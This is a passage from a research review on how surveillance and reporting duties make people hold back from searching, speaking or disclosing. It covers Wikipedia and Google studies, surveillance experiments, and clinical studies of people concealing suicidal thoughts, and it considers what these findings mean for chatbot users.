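Salzberg also objects that Homeland Security drew up the list in 2011 and public interest has since shifted. The list includes al-Qaeda but not Syria or Islamic State, whose article has drawn more than 600,000 views a month since July 2015, more than any of the 48 articles on the list. Penney answers that Salzberg offers no evidence that the terms had gone stale, and that adding Syria by hand would have been cherry-picking. He is right about the cherry-picking, but a fixed list of news topics tends to lose readers as the news changes. That may be one reason for the slow decline after June 2013, though hardly for a sudden drop in one month.

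The four most-read articles in the set were "Pakistan", "Iran", "Nigeria" and "Afghanistan". Salzberg shows that traffic to none of them changed direction in June 2013. Penney replies that his raters found these topics among the least sensitive, so nobody should expect readers to avoid them. His reply is fair, but because these articles had the most readers, they also weighed heavily in the totals he used for his first results.

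The comparison articles have a worse problem. To show what would have happened to the terrorism articles without Snowden, a comparison group should at least have followed a similar trend before the disclosures, but none did. Before June 2013, the terrorism articles were gaining readers, the infrastructure articles were losing them, and the other two groups had no clear trend. One of the "popular" articles was "Deaths in 2012", which drew about two million views a month until that December and almost none soon afterwards. Penney says, correctly, that perfect comparison groups are often impossible to find. Salzberg nevertheless stood by this objection in *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019), after reading the reply.

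### Phones, countries and how long it lasted

*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, points out that readers were moving from computers to phones in these years and that Penney's counts for the terrorism articles leave phones out. His figure for the whole of English Wikipedia does include phones, so subtracting its 15% drop doesn't correct for the move. Salzberg's replication code shows that Penney's later models for the court case included Wikipedia's total desktop traffic as a control, and he still reported a significant drop. Because people change devices gradually, the move to phones could explain some of the slow decline after June 2013, but not a fall within a month.

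The same gap weakens the best evidence against a lasting effect. Salzberg collected views of the articles from July 2015 to November 2018 and found many months with as many views as the highest months before the disclosures. But his later figures include views from phones, which add more than 100,000 for "Hamas" in May 2018 alone. Leaving phones out exaggerates Penney's decline and including them exaggerates Salzberg's recovery, so neither study shows how long the effect lasted. Sören Preibusch studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity. He found that people changed their behaviour after the disclosures but soon returned to their old habits, though his data end in January 2014.

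The page counts also don't include readers' countries. Britons, Indians and Nigerians read the English Wikipedia too, so Penney couldn't tell whether Americans had become cautious about their own government or people elsewhere had become cautious about a foreign one.

### Google searches in 41 countries

Google does break down its search figures by country. Alex Marthews, of the non-profit group Digital Fourth, and Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, designed the study that Penney adapted. They first circulated it in 2014, and their 2017 version covers 41 countries and 523,340 observations. The data come from Google Trends, which reports how popular a search term is in a given place and period.

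They too started from the Homeland Security keywords, and added terms that might be embarrassing and others that should not worry anyone. Raters then judged whether each term could get the searcher into trouble with the government or with a friend. This distinction matters because people who fear the police would be expected to avoid different searches from people who fear gossip.

Searches for sensitive terms fell after June 2013, but by less than Wikipedia views. The fall was 5% in the 2015 version of the study, which Penney cites. In another version, it was roughly 10% for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government. Wittes (2014), in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, records that Tucker had seen reasons to expect no change, and even an effect of this size is surprising in searches across whole countries.

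Americans mostly cut back on the searches that might interest the government. According to Priceonomics, they kept looking up "escorts" and "gender reassignment", while people in other countries searched less for such personal terms. The American pattern fits the idea that people weigh a penalty, because they gave up the searches that carried one. The foreign pattern is harder to explain this way, since someone in another country has little reason to think that the NSA cares about an embarrassing search. The news may have damaged trust in Google more generally. But *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a StatsChat blog post about the first version, found a small but definite change in the United States and none elsewhere. It called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

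Google Trends gives each term's share of all searches on a scale from 0 to 100, so a term's score can fall because people are searching more for other things, even if they search for that term as often as before. The scores also can't be converted into a number of lost searches. The data in the 2015 version end in December 2013, so they also leave open whether any change lasted.

People may also have taken their questions to another search engine. Rosso and colleagues (2020) studied the rise of DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, after the disclosures. Its growth supports the view that people were thinking about privacy, which a drop in Google searches alone can't establish. But it also means that people made some of the missing Google searches elsewhere. This matters for users, because those who switched search engines could still get answers.

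Tucker (2021), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, concludes from this research that mass digital surveillance has a meaningful chilling effect on the use of both Wikipedia and Google. The two studies support each other, since they used different data and found a fall at the same time. But both used the Homeland Security keywords and covered June 2013 and the following summer. If the holidays or the aftermath of the Boston bombing skewed one study's results, they probably skewed the other's.

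### Later legal shocks

Studies of other events have not helped much so far, although they should, because each event coincides with different news. Maaß and colleagues (2024) examined Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which required large social networks to remove illegal posts quickly, and Mak and colleagues (2024) examined Hong Kong. Their results were weak or ran against the chilling hypothesis.

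NetzDG is a poor match for the Snowden disclosures because it concerns public posts. People may post out of anger or solidarity, and they have an audience to impress, which they don't have when reading an encyclopedia. Still, the later studies suggest that not every alarming law or scandal causes a visible drop in the data. Researchers are also more likely to write about a drop than about finding none.

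### From page views to conversations

Studies of the June 2013 disclosures make it likely that people across the population avoided sensitive topics, by roughly 5 to 10% for the most sensitive ones after adjusting for general changes in traffic. Because the studies didn't follow individual readers, they don't show who avoided what. A 10% fall could mean that one reader in ten stayed away entirely or that everyone read slightly less. The studies therefore can't identify a within-person effect, which is a change in one person's behaviour between occasions.

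Penney cites a survey by the writers' organisation PEN America in which 16% of 520 American writers said in October 2013 that they had avoided searches or websites on topics that might seem suspicious. Another 12% had seriously considered doing so. He also quotes a Wikipedia editor who, interviewed two years after the disclosures, said they had held back from adding references to the article on Snowden for fear that someone might trace them. Writers and Wikipedia editors think about surveillance more than most people do, and they may overstate their own caution.

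Applying the result to chatbots is even harder, and outside researchers would need a company's logs just to repeat the count. Wikipedia readers who fear surveillance can only open the "Car bomb" article or avoid it, while chatbot users can also edit their questions. A scandal could therefore change much of what people tell chatbots without reducing the number of chats.

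## Experiments that make internet users feel watched

Experimenters can choose at random who gets a reminder of surveillance and compare those people with the rest, whereas researchers who count page views have to guess what readers would have done without news of surveillance. But experiments are less realistic, because participants know they are in a study and risk little by taking part.

### Six weeks in Switzerland

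Festic and colleagues ran the most careful of these experiments in September and October 2023. They recruited 1,026 people, all at least 16 years old, from a panel run by the polling firm YouGov. The sample had roughly the same mix of men and women, age groups and levels of schooling as internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Each person received 19 prompts on their phone or computer, one every three days. The analysis covers the 827 people who answered at least 12. The researchers told participants that the study was about reading news online.

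Each prompt consisted of a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating, health apps or what people watch on Netflix. Both came in an ordinary version and a surveillance version. On abortion, for example, the ordinary article covered a new ban in some American states, while the surveillance article covered women deleting their period-tracking apps for fear of how others might use the data under the ban.

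Each person had a 70% chance of getting the surveillance version, drawn separately at every prompt. Someone might read about tracking on Monday and get an ordinary story on Thursday, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers on the two days. In an earlier test of the materials on 2,974 other people, the articles made participants feel more watched, but the notification about data use had no significant effect of its own.

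The researchers then asked whether the person felt comfortable searching for sensitive information on the topic and, if so, had them paste in a result with its link. They asked how comfortable the person would be sharing an opinion on the topic online, from 1 to 5. For some topics they also asked a personal question, such as whether the person had had a COVID vaccination. The possible answers were yes, no, and "I don't feel comfortable answering this question online".

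People who had just read a story about surveillance were less comfortable on all three measures. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets, some calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors.

| Measure | Same person, surveillance story against ordinary story | Different people, surveillance story every time against never |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion (1 to 5) | −0.17 (−0.21 to −0.13) | −0.42 (−0.93 to +0.09) |
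| Searching | odds ratio 0.87 (0.79 to 0.95) | −19 percentage points (−37 to −1) |
| Disclosing personal information | odds ratio 0.77 (0.64 to 0.93) | −3 percentage points (−9 to +3) |

An odds ratio of 0.87 means the odds of searching fell by 13%. Someone who would normally search half the time would do so about 47% of the time after reading a surveillance story. A 50% chance of disclosure would fall to about 44%. The 0.17-point drop in comfort with sharing an opinion is about a sixth of how much one person's answers typically varied from prompt to prompt. Women were 0.36 points less comfortable than men whatever they had read, a gap about twice as large as the effect of the story.

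### The same person and different people

The middle column of the table gives within-person effects. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation:

comfort = a + β × (exposed − own average) + time + background + error

"Exposed" is 1 after a surveillance story and 0 after an ordinary one. "Own average" is the share of a person's prompts that carried a surveillance story, and a is that person's usual comfort. If someone got the surveillance version at 13 of the 19 prompts, their average is 0.68, and the bracket is 0.32 on surveillance days and −0.68 on the others. These two values always differ by 1, whatever the average, so β is the change in that person's comfort. A shy person and a talkative one can have the same β because each has their own a.

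For the last column, the researchers averaged each person's answers over the six weeks and tested whether people who happened to get more surveillance stories were less comfortable overall. The link was significant only for searching. They conclude that people mostly react in the moment, and that these reactions don't necessarily become stable differences between people.

That may be true, but this comparison was too imprecise to tell. Everybody had the same 70% chance of drawing a surveillance story, so most people drew between 11 and 15 of them. If a story lowers comfort by 0.17 on the day and does nothing afterwards, someone who drew 15 should average about 0.04 points less than someone who drew 11. People's usual comfort levels varied far more than that, with a standard deviation of 0.82. The standard error was 0.26, so the coefficient would have had to be about −0.5, three times the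 within-person effect, to count as significant. The estimate of −0.42 is compatible with no effect, the within-person effect, or caution that builds up as people read more stories.

So the experiment is good evidence that a surveillance story makes people more cautious for a few minutes, but it is weak evidence on whether the caution lasts. The trends over the six weeks are inconclusive because comfort with sharing opinions rose from one prompt to the next, while comfort with disclosing personal information fell.

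### Why the stories worked

The surveillance stories barely changed how watched people felt. Participants rated statements such as "My every move is watched online" from 1 to 5, and the stories raised their score by 0.04 points, from about 3.7. Their comfort with sharing an opinion dropped by four times as much. This is a strange result if people hold back because of a general sense of being watched.

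A likelier explanation is that some stories gave a specific reason for caution. A woman who reads that others are deleting their period trackers learns that the subject may be risky to discuss, even if she feels no more watched in general. This would fit the idea that people weigh the possible penalty for what they say. It also suggests that a report of a divorce lawyer reading someone's chats could silence users more than a line in a privacy policy would.

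Festic and colleagues left two of the 19 topics out of the main analysis, online child grooming and household electricity use, because the surveillance versions of those articles hadn't made people feel more watched. The decision is defensible, though it probably makes the result look slightly stronger.

The following spring they invited 33 participants to five two-hour focus groups. They had planned to compare people who showed a chilling effect with people who didn't, but found nobody in the second category, so they compared more and less affected people. This is hard to reconcile with their own model, in which individual reactions ranged from about −0.50 to +0.17. On those figures, roughly one person in six became a little more comfortable sharing opinions after a surveillance story. The researchers mention a "warming effect", which they call rare and attribute to reactance.

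The focus groups were more useful on demand effects, which arise when participants give the answers they think a researcher wants. None of the participants had worked out what the study was about, and some thought it tested how well they could find information online. Nora, aged 24, had once noticed that the text at the bottom of the notification was different but hadn't given it much thought.

Most participants recognised themselves in their results. Those who didn't said they held back less in the experiment than in everyday life because they trusted the university. The researchers infer that the experiment understates the real effect. Trust in the university is a good reason to think so, but the participants' agreement is a weaker one because they were sitting opposite the experts who had just presented the findings.

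### Reminders, cookies and advertisements

Earlier experiments mostly reminded people of surveillance once and then asked what they would do. In 2016, communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff used such a reminder to study the spiral of silence, the tendency to keep minority views quiet. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* introduces the study. Stoycheff told some participants that the government might monitor their online activity, showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes on Islamic State, and asked whether they would comment on or share it. The reminder made people less willing to speak when they believed most Americans disagreed with them. The drop occurred mainly among those who thought the surveillance was justified.

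People who approve of surveillance presumably think they have nothing to hide, so Schauer's theory of fear and punishment wouldn't predict that they in particular would go quiet. Penney's theory of conformity explains their silence better. But the result depends on how people think others would react to their opinion, and a chatbot user has no audience of other people.

In 2023 Stoycheff tested everyday website practices instead of government surveillance. She showed 540 Americans a website's privacy policy that mentioned either cookies, the small files that let websites recognise and track visitors, or content moderation, the removal of posts that break a site's rules. Both made people feel worse, but only the mention of cookies made them more cautious. In The Conversation's *Browser cookies make people more cautious online, study finds*, she describes the feelings as anger and fear, and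 the caution as a lower stated desire to express opinions, search for information and go against the status quo.

Stoycheff tested whether a notice silences people through the feelings it causes, and her results count against a simple version of that idea. Content moderation upset people without silencing them. When she added a national security justification, people were less afraid but just as silent. Feeling bad doesn't seem to be enough to silence people, who seem to need a reason to think that someone is recording them.

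The Living Library's abstract of *Sharing is Daring*, a separate experiment, suggests that prominent cookie notices and consent options can trigger the conformity that privacy law is meant to prevent. In the Swiss pretest, however, a notification about data use had no significant effect. The participants may have seen so many of these notifications that they no longer read them.

Strycharz and Segijn (2024), in *Ethical side-effect of dataveillance in advertising*, studied companies that track people to choose advertisements. They surveyed 334 people and ran an online experiment with 536, in the United States and the Netherlands. They compared online profiling, where a company infers what a person is like from their browsing, with watermarking, where a phone picks up a hidden signal in a broadcast, revealing what its owner is watching. Watermarking accounted for most of the chilling effect,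 perhaps because people are used to profiling and find a listening phone creepy.

The effect was also more common among Americans than among the Dutch, who live under European data protection law. A comparison of only two countries can't separate the law's effect from that of their other differences. But Swiss law is close to the European rules, so Festic and colleagues might have found a larger effect in the United States.

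### The browser histories

Only one of these teams looked at what people did in their own browsers. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) studied 500 Austrian students, most of them women, in *Is knowledge power?*. One group watched a video about how companies collect data, another watched a video that also explained how people can protect themselves, and a third watched nothing. All 500 answered questionnaires, and 252 also shared their browser histories.

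Both videos made the students more worried about privacy, and the second also made them more confident that they could protect themselves. But neither led them to take more precautions or use online services less, and Festic and colleagues report that the group that saw the purely factual video even showed less of a chilling effect over time. Stubenvoll and Binder suspect the reason is privacy fatigue, a weariness with the subject that resembles resignation.

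The null result is a reason not to infer people's behaviour from their worries, but it doesn't refute the Swiss finding. If the 252 students were spread evenly over the three groups, each group had about 84, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.43 standard deviations between two groups. The Swiss effect on sharing opinions was about 0.13 standard deviations. The researchers would have needed around 900 students in each group to detect an effect that small by comparing groups of different people. The materials also differed, since the videos were lessons and the Swiss articles were about people who had something to fear.

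### Penney's hypothetical scenarios

People report much stronger reactions when a researcher asks them to imagine being watched. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, put a set of invented situations to 1,212 American internet users, whom he recruited through a crowdsourcing service in one week of March 2014. In some of them the government or an internet company monitored people's activity. In others there was a vague new law against cyberbullying, the respondent received a legal notice about something they had posted, or a friend mentioned receiving one for illegal downloading. These are the shares who said the situation would change their behaviour:

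| Situation | Less likely to speak or write on certain topics | More careful about what they say | More careful about what they search for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal notice to the respondent | 75% | 81% | 59% |
| Government surveillance | 62% | 78% | 78% |
| Legal notice to a friend | not asked | 76% | 77% |
| Company surveillance | not asked | 61% | 65% |
| Vague law on cyberbullying | 39% | 69% | answers evenly spread |

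Penney predicts that personal threats chill people most. The two columns on speech support this, but the column on searches doesn't. For searches, the personal notice ranked below surveillance by a company. Penney mistakenly gives the personal notice's figure as 77% in his discussion, but that figure belongs to the friend's notice. The simplest explanation for the ranking is that a complaint about something a person has posted doesn't make searching any riskier, while a friend's trouble over illegal downloads does. People would answer this way if they were weighing the risk of a penalty.

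Of Penney's scenarios, the one in which an internet company does the watching is closest to using a chatbot. When Penney changed only the watcher, from the government to an internet company, the share of people who would be more careful about what they say fell from 78% to 61%. Penney thinks people expect a company to look out only for its commercial interests. Someone who knew that the company could pass conversations to the police might not distinguish between the company and the government.

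These percentages can't be taken as forecasts. Respondents could tell what answer the researcher expected from the statement they rated, "I would be more careful about what I search for online", and many people agree with a reasonable-sounding statement whatever it is about. The survey also had no harmless situation for comparison, which would have shown how many people agree by default. The Swiss experiment gives some idea of the exaggeration. If 62% of its participants had dropped by one point on the five-point scale, the average would have fallen by 0.62, but it fell by 0.17. Part of the gap arises because the Swiss participants were reading about surveillance they already lived with, while Penney's respondents were imagining the moment of finding out.

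### Who holds back most

In Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017), Penney wrote that younger users, women, and people who had followed the news about the NSA were the most affected. His tables only partly support this. They use gamma, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. For government surveillance, gamma between age and caution in searching was −0.17, so younger people were somewhat more cautious, but for speaking it was only −0.07. For gender, it was practically zero on every surveillance measure, though women did react more strongly than men to the personal legal notice.

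Following the NSA news was associated with caution, with a gamma of 0.10 to 0.13. Learning about surveillance may make people cautious, but cautious people may also be more likely to follow the news. Comparing different people at one moment leaves this problem unresolved, which is why the Swiss design is worth its complications.

Festic and colleagues found that older people, women and people without a university education were less comfortable searching and giving opinions to begin with. They found no consistent sign that any of these groups reacted more strongly to the surveillance stories. But they could test this properly only for opinions, because their statistical models of how each person changed gave no usable results for searching and disclosing.

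The findings on age may be compatible, although younger people were more affected in one study and older people were less comfortable in the other. Penney asked people whether they *would become* more careful, and older people who already say little online have less room to do so.

### What a small effect is worth

Daoust Braun et al. (2026), from the same Zurich research group, note that effects in this field tend to be small. Small effects can still matter if they recur. A drop from 50% to 47% makes little difference to one person on one afternoon, but hundreds of millions of chatbot users would ask many fewer questions. This assumes that the effect returns with each reminder of being watched, and people might get used to the reminders.

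The experiments may also understate the effect. Even after an ordinary story, the Swiss participants scored 3.69 out of 5 for feeling watched, so the researchers were measuring what one more reminder does to people who have lived with surveillance for years. Nobody can measure the whole effect, because that would require a group of internet users who had never heard of tracking.

The studies are hard to combine because each team wrote its own questions. Averaging their results would mix measures of comfort, intentions and willingness to comment on Facebook. *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* introduced the first validated questionnaire for chilling effects in May 2026.

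### From comfort to conversation

None of these experiments involved people talking to an AI system, and the participants had no need for the information they were asked to find. When Festic and colleagues asked people to look up sensitive information, the researchers chose the topic, and participants lost nothing by declining. A woman who wants to know whether she can take a sleeping tablet with her antidepressant has a strong reason to ask. In terms of the inequality b > p × L, the experiments set the benefit of asking, b, close to zero, where even slight fear is enough to change someone's decision. They would therefore overstate the effect of fear on urgent questions, though their estimates may be about right for idle ones.

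The experiments also differed from chatbot use in who received the information. Participants disclosed facts to a university they trusted and imagined giving their opinions to other people. A chatbot replies, asks follow-up questions such as what else the user is taking, and may seem less likely to judge than a person. Users could tell it more than they would put in a survey, or hold back when they remember who owns it.

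The experiments mainly measured avoidance. Participants could decline to search or to answer, but they had no opportunity to write a long question and leave out a detail, such as drinking wine. Festic and colleagues scored any yes or no to a personal question as a sign of comfort, so even a false answer would have counted as openness. An unvaccinated person who ticked "yes" out of fear would have been recorded as comfortable answering, and the researchers would have needed vaccination records to detect the lie.

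## What patients and research subjects disclose when confidentiality has limits

Fear of being reported is an old problem in medicine, since doctors and therapists must break confidentiality in some cases. Medical researchers can sometimes detect the lies this fear causes by asking people the same question under different conditions. If 5% of soldiers admit to suicidal thoughts on an anonymous form and 1% on a form that goes into their medical records, most of the difference probably comes from soldiers who lied on the second form.

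### The same question with and without a consequence

Researchers at the University of Maryland asked adolescents about suicidal thoughts during a study on preventing alcohol use and HIV. They had to decide whether a "yes" obliged them to tell somebody, which their conference abstract, *Adolescent preventive health research at a crossroads* (2001), called "a murky area where ethics, confidentiality, and research intersect". *Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003) compared the answers before and after the consent form said that the team would pass them on. *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013) says that 8% of 12- to 17-year-olds reported suicidal thoughts when promised confidentiality, compared with 1% when they knew their parents would be told.

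Some of the missing 7% may never have had such thoughts. A teenager who ticks "yes" as a joke has a good reason to stop once the answer goes to a parent. The team also compared two periods instead of assigning the forms at random. Neither joke answers nor differences between the periods seem enough to explain why admissions fell by seven-eighths. Staying silent can also be sensible, because telling parents may increase the danger if trouble at home prompted the thoughts, as Ruiz-Canela and colleagues note.

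The US Army requires soldiers returning from deployment to complete a health assessment, and their answers go into their medical records. In 2008, the army psychiatrist Christopher Warner and colleagues asked 2,500 members of a brigade leaving Iraq to answer the same mental health questions again anonymously, and 1,712 agreed. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* (2011) lists soldiers' reasons for hiding problems on the official form, including worries about their careers and what their superiors would think. Many also believed that admitting a problem would delay their return home, though this was never official policy.

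For *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015), 789 members of the US National Guard completed two questionnaires about current suicidal thoughts. They knew that their answers to one could lead to a referral to military mental health staff, and that nobody would pass on their answers to the other.

| Who answered | What they reported | Answer stays private | Answer may have consequences |
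|---|---|---|---|
| American adolescents | Suicidal thoughts | 8% | 1% |
| US soldiers leaving Iraq | Suicidal thoughts | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| US soldiers leaving Iraq | Depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 12.1% | 4.2% |
| US National Guard | Suicidal thoughts | 9.4% | 6.0% |

The soldiers in Warner's anonymous sample were volunteers, and those with problems may have been more willing to take part. But even if none of the 788 who declined had any symptoms, the anonymous rate of depression or PTSD would be 8.3%, still twice the official rate. Oddly, only a fifth of the soldiers who screened positive said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the official form, though the rates suggest that the official screening missed about two-thirds of cases. Perhaps some were reluctant to admit even their discomfort, or gave whatever answers would get them home fastest.

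The National Guard figures show how unreliable such answers can be. About 74 people admitted to suicidal thoughts on the private questionnaire, and about 46 of them denied having any on the reportable one. Fear of a referral seems to explain those denials, but it can't explain why about 18 people did the reverse. Overall, the reportable questionnaire had about 27 fewer admissions, a difference of 3.4% of the sample. Everybody answered the questionnaires in the same order, which may also have affected the results. Admissions fell by about a third in this comparison, the only one that followed the same individuals, and by between two-thirds and seven-eighths in the other two.

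### Staying below the threshold

Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, recruited people who had thought about killing themselves in the past six months and sent three short surveys a day to their phones for 30 days. Participants rated statements such as "I think about taking my life" from 1 to 5. If they rated this statement or "I want to die" 3 or higher, a member of the team tried to phone them within 12 hours. A flagged message can similarly bring in staff at a chatbot company. The researchers had explained the safety procedure and the limits of confidentiality to participants beforehand.

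Of the 81 participants who remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) said they had hidden them or given a lower number at least once, and 26 had done so repeatedly. The most common reason for considering this, which at least 70% ticked, was not wanting a call from the research team. About half feared that emergency services would come to check on them, and about a third feared involuntary hospitalisation. The team spoke to 33 people in 78 calls, none of which led to police involvement or a hospital admission.

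These participants were mostly avoiding a phone call, a much milder consequence than a police visit. But the study had no group without the calls, so some might have hidden their thoughts anyway. They also answered from memory, and the list of reasons included contact, police and hospital but not embarrassment. A few wrote in guilt, embarrassment or feeling like a burden under "other", and more would probably have chosen these reasons if they had been listed.

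Participants who had taken two or more calls were the most likely to have lowered a rating (65%), possibly because they had more suicidal thoughts to play down. However, fewer of them mentioned hospital as a reason for hiding their thoughts. When the researchers asked what would make honest answers easier, 23 of the 43 people who gave a usable reply wanted the team to drop some of the safety measures. Three said instead that knowing someone would check on them made them more comfortable.

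### What a promise is worth

In the studies described so far, people had been warned, or already knew, that an answer might have consequences. Ford and colleagues (1997) instead tested a promise of confidentiality in the best-known randomised trial, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*. They played a recording of a doctor's appointment to 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Some heard the doctor promise confidentiality without exceptions, some heard a promise with exceptions, and some heard no mention of it. The students then said anonymously how they would behave with this doctor.

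Of those who heard either promise of confidentiality, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard none. The paper reports a p-value of 0.02 alongside a regression coefficient, but comparing the two percentages directly gives about 0.09, so the evidence for this 7.5-percentage-point increase is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. The effect on seeking care was clearer, with 67% willing to do so in future after a promise and 53% without one.

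After the unconditional promise, 72% of the students would return to the doctor, compared with 62% after the conditional promise and 53% when the doctor didn't mention confidentiality. The students apparently didn't take silence to mean that their secrets were safe. They were only imagining a visit, but the result suggests that honestly stating the limits can be better than saying nothing. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in treating minors, cites a finding that most adolescents had never talked about confidentiality with their mental health provider.

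People who stay away also tend to be those who most need help. In an analysis of home interviews with 1,123 boys and 1,315 girls in the United States, summarised by NEJM Clinician, boys who gave confidentiality as a reason for skipping care had more depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts than other boys. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues describe a school depression-screening programme in which requiring parents' permission lowered participation and disproportionately excluded high-risk students. Comparing the answers of people who do take part therefore misses what those who stay away would have disclosed.

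### Shame and consequences

A soldier may hide his depression because he fears for his career or because he finds it humiliating, and an anonymous form removes both reasons. Researchers have tried to separate the two by asking people why they withheld information, and by using forms that carry people's names while promising that their answers will have no consequences.

The largest survey of this kind concerned ordinary medical visits. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, asked 4,510 American adults in two online samples whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things, such as a poor diet, a medication they were taking, or that they had not understood the instructions. In the younger sample, 81% had done so, compared with 61% in the older one. The table shows four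 of the reasons people gave, each as a share of the things they had kept back. People could choose more than one reason.

| Reason | Younger sample (average age 36) | Older sample (average age 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't want judgement or a lecture | 82% | 64% |
| Embarrassed to admit it | 61% | 50% |
| Didn't want it in the medical record | 35% | 31% |
| Didn't want the clinician to tell the family | 13% | 13% |

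Shame is the more common motive here, but a third is a lot of people to cite the medical record when most of the secrets concerned diet, exercise and pills. Few people risk their job or their children by admitting that they don't exercise. The survey also comes closest to the case of the woman with the sleeping tablets, since 10 to 16% had deliberately left out a medication. People in worse health were somewhat more likely to hold something back, so again the patients most at risk from bad advice told their clinicians less.

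Therapy clients' reasons for hiding something can depend on what they are hiding. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) reports why 66 psychotherapy clients had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist, in their own words. Seventy percent feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalisation, which some expected even for mild thoughts. Shame was the second most common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the therapist somehow reduced or controlled the threat of these consequences. Blanchard's *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (2017) notes that shame has often been the most common reason in studies of what therapy clients hide in general.

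The newest international evidence complicates this. *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had ever had suicidal thoughts, asking whether they had denied or concealed those thoughts from a clinician. The share who had ranged from 7% in Taiwan to 48% in the United States, so American figures may not apply to other countries. The most common type of reason, at 36%, was what the researchers call negative internal experiences, not the fear of consequences. Blanchard's respondents were in therapy and mostly thinking about one feared outcome, whereas this survey covered many health systems.

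When people explain their motives, they may be giving a reason they came up with afterwards. In *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (2012), Fear, Seddon and colleagues instead varied whether a questionnaire asked people to identify themselves. They surveyed 611 British troops in Iraq, alternating between a version that asked for name, address and service number and one that didn't. They promised both groups that commanders would not see any answers and that nobody would refer them for care.

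Of the troops who gave their names, 1.7% (5 people) had probable PTSD, compared with 4.8% (15 people) of those who answered anonymously. With so few cases, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and symptoms of common mental disorders showed no significant difference. The answers about seeking help are more informative. More troops said anonymously that it would be embarrassing (42% against 33%) and that others would see them as weak (47% against 34%), while about 41% of both groups thought it would harm their career. Putting one's name to an answer seems to suppress admissions of shame even if it has no official consequence. However, some troops may not have believed the promise of confidentiality. They were also more willing to say anonymously that their leaders discouraged the use of mental health services, which a soldier might fear a commander reading.

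### When the law requires a report

Patients may stop disclosing crimes when doing so could send them to prison. In 1988, Maryland began requiring therapists to report child sexual abuse that adult patients disclosed committing while in treatment, and in 1989 it extended the requirement to abuse committed before treatment. The Los Angeles Times article *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned* describes what Fred Berlin, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins University, found at the university's clinic for sexual disorders. Before the first law, an average of 21 patients a year disclosed abuse during treatment, and afterward none did. About seven abusers a year had come to the clinic voluntarily, and after the second law none did.

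The order of events supports Berlin's view that the laws caused the silence. Abusers who come to a clinic for the first time have past abuse to confess, and they stopped coming when it became reportable. This is also the clearest case in medicine of people going from withholding information to avoiding care as the duty to report widened. But the figures come from a single clinic, and Berlin criticized the laws.

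Therapists may also have changed their behaviour. *Therapist Thwarts Child Abuse Reporting Law* (Peters, 1991) describes a prominent Maryland psychiatrist who admitted deliberately circumventing the state's reporting law. A therapist who warns patients before they confess will record fewer confessions, even if those patients would otherwise have confessed. The counts also don't show whether children were worse off, because a confidential confession protects a child only if the therapist can then prevent further abuse. Virginia Weisz, a lawyer and visiting professor in psychiatry, thought therapists paid too little attention to the victims.

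### From the clinic to the chatbot

People also tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, drugs and violence, so the losses they fear can be as large as in these studies, but those losses are much less likely. The adolescents in Maryland knew that a "yes" would reach their parents, so p in the inequality b > p × L was close to 1. A chatbot user faces a small and unknown chance that a person will read the message, and a smaller one that the company will refer it to the police. For users who know the odds, the drop from 8% to 1% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Users who believe that any mention of suicide brings the police might well react as strongly as the adolescents did.

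Patients know who their clinician is, and the clinician is legally required to keep their secrets and, in defined cases, to reveal them. Patients can ask what those cases are before they say anything. A chatbot can state its company's policy, but it can't promise how the company's staff will apply it.

The studies also required people to answer. A soldier had to tick "yes" or "no" on a form, so if he was afraid, the easiest response was to lie. Chatbot users choose what to bring up, so the same fear would more often lead them to leave out a detail or avoid the subject. They also have more to gain from honesty. For both reasons, they would probably lie less often than the soldiers did.

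Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* mentions a study in which nearly 60% of those who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. They may have been ashamed to tell the interviewer or afraid that the interviewer would send help, and the result doesn't show which. Shame should matter less with a machine, but someone logged in to a chatbot under their own email address is in much the same position as the British troops with the named form, except that the troops were promised that nobody would act on what they wrote.

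## Experiments with chatbots and virtual interviewers

Experiments with virtual interviewers can separate shame from fear of the consequences by keeping the conversation the same and changing only what people believe about the listener. The two are harder to tell apart when a telephone interview replaces an app, because the call changes both who is listening and what can happen next. Other experiments keep the chatbot the same and change what people learn about their data. Most of these experiments are small, and several ask people to imagine a conversation instead of having one, but they still come closer to everyday use of AI systems than research on web searches or medical forms does.

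### The same interviewer, with and without a person behind it

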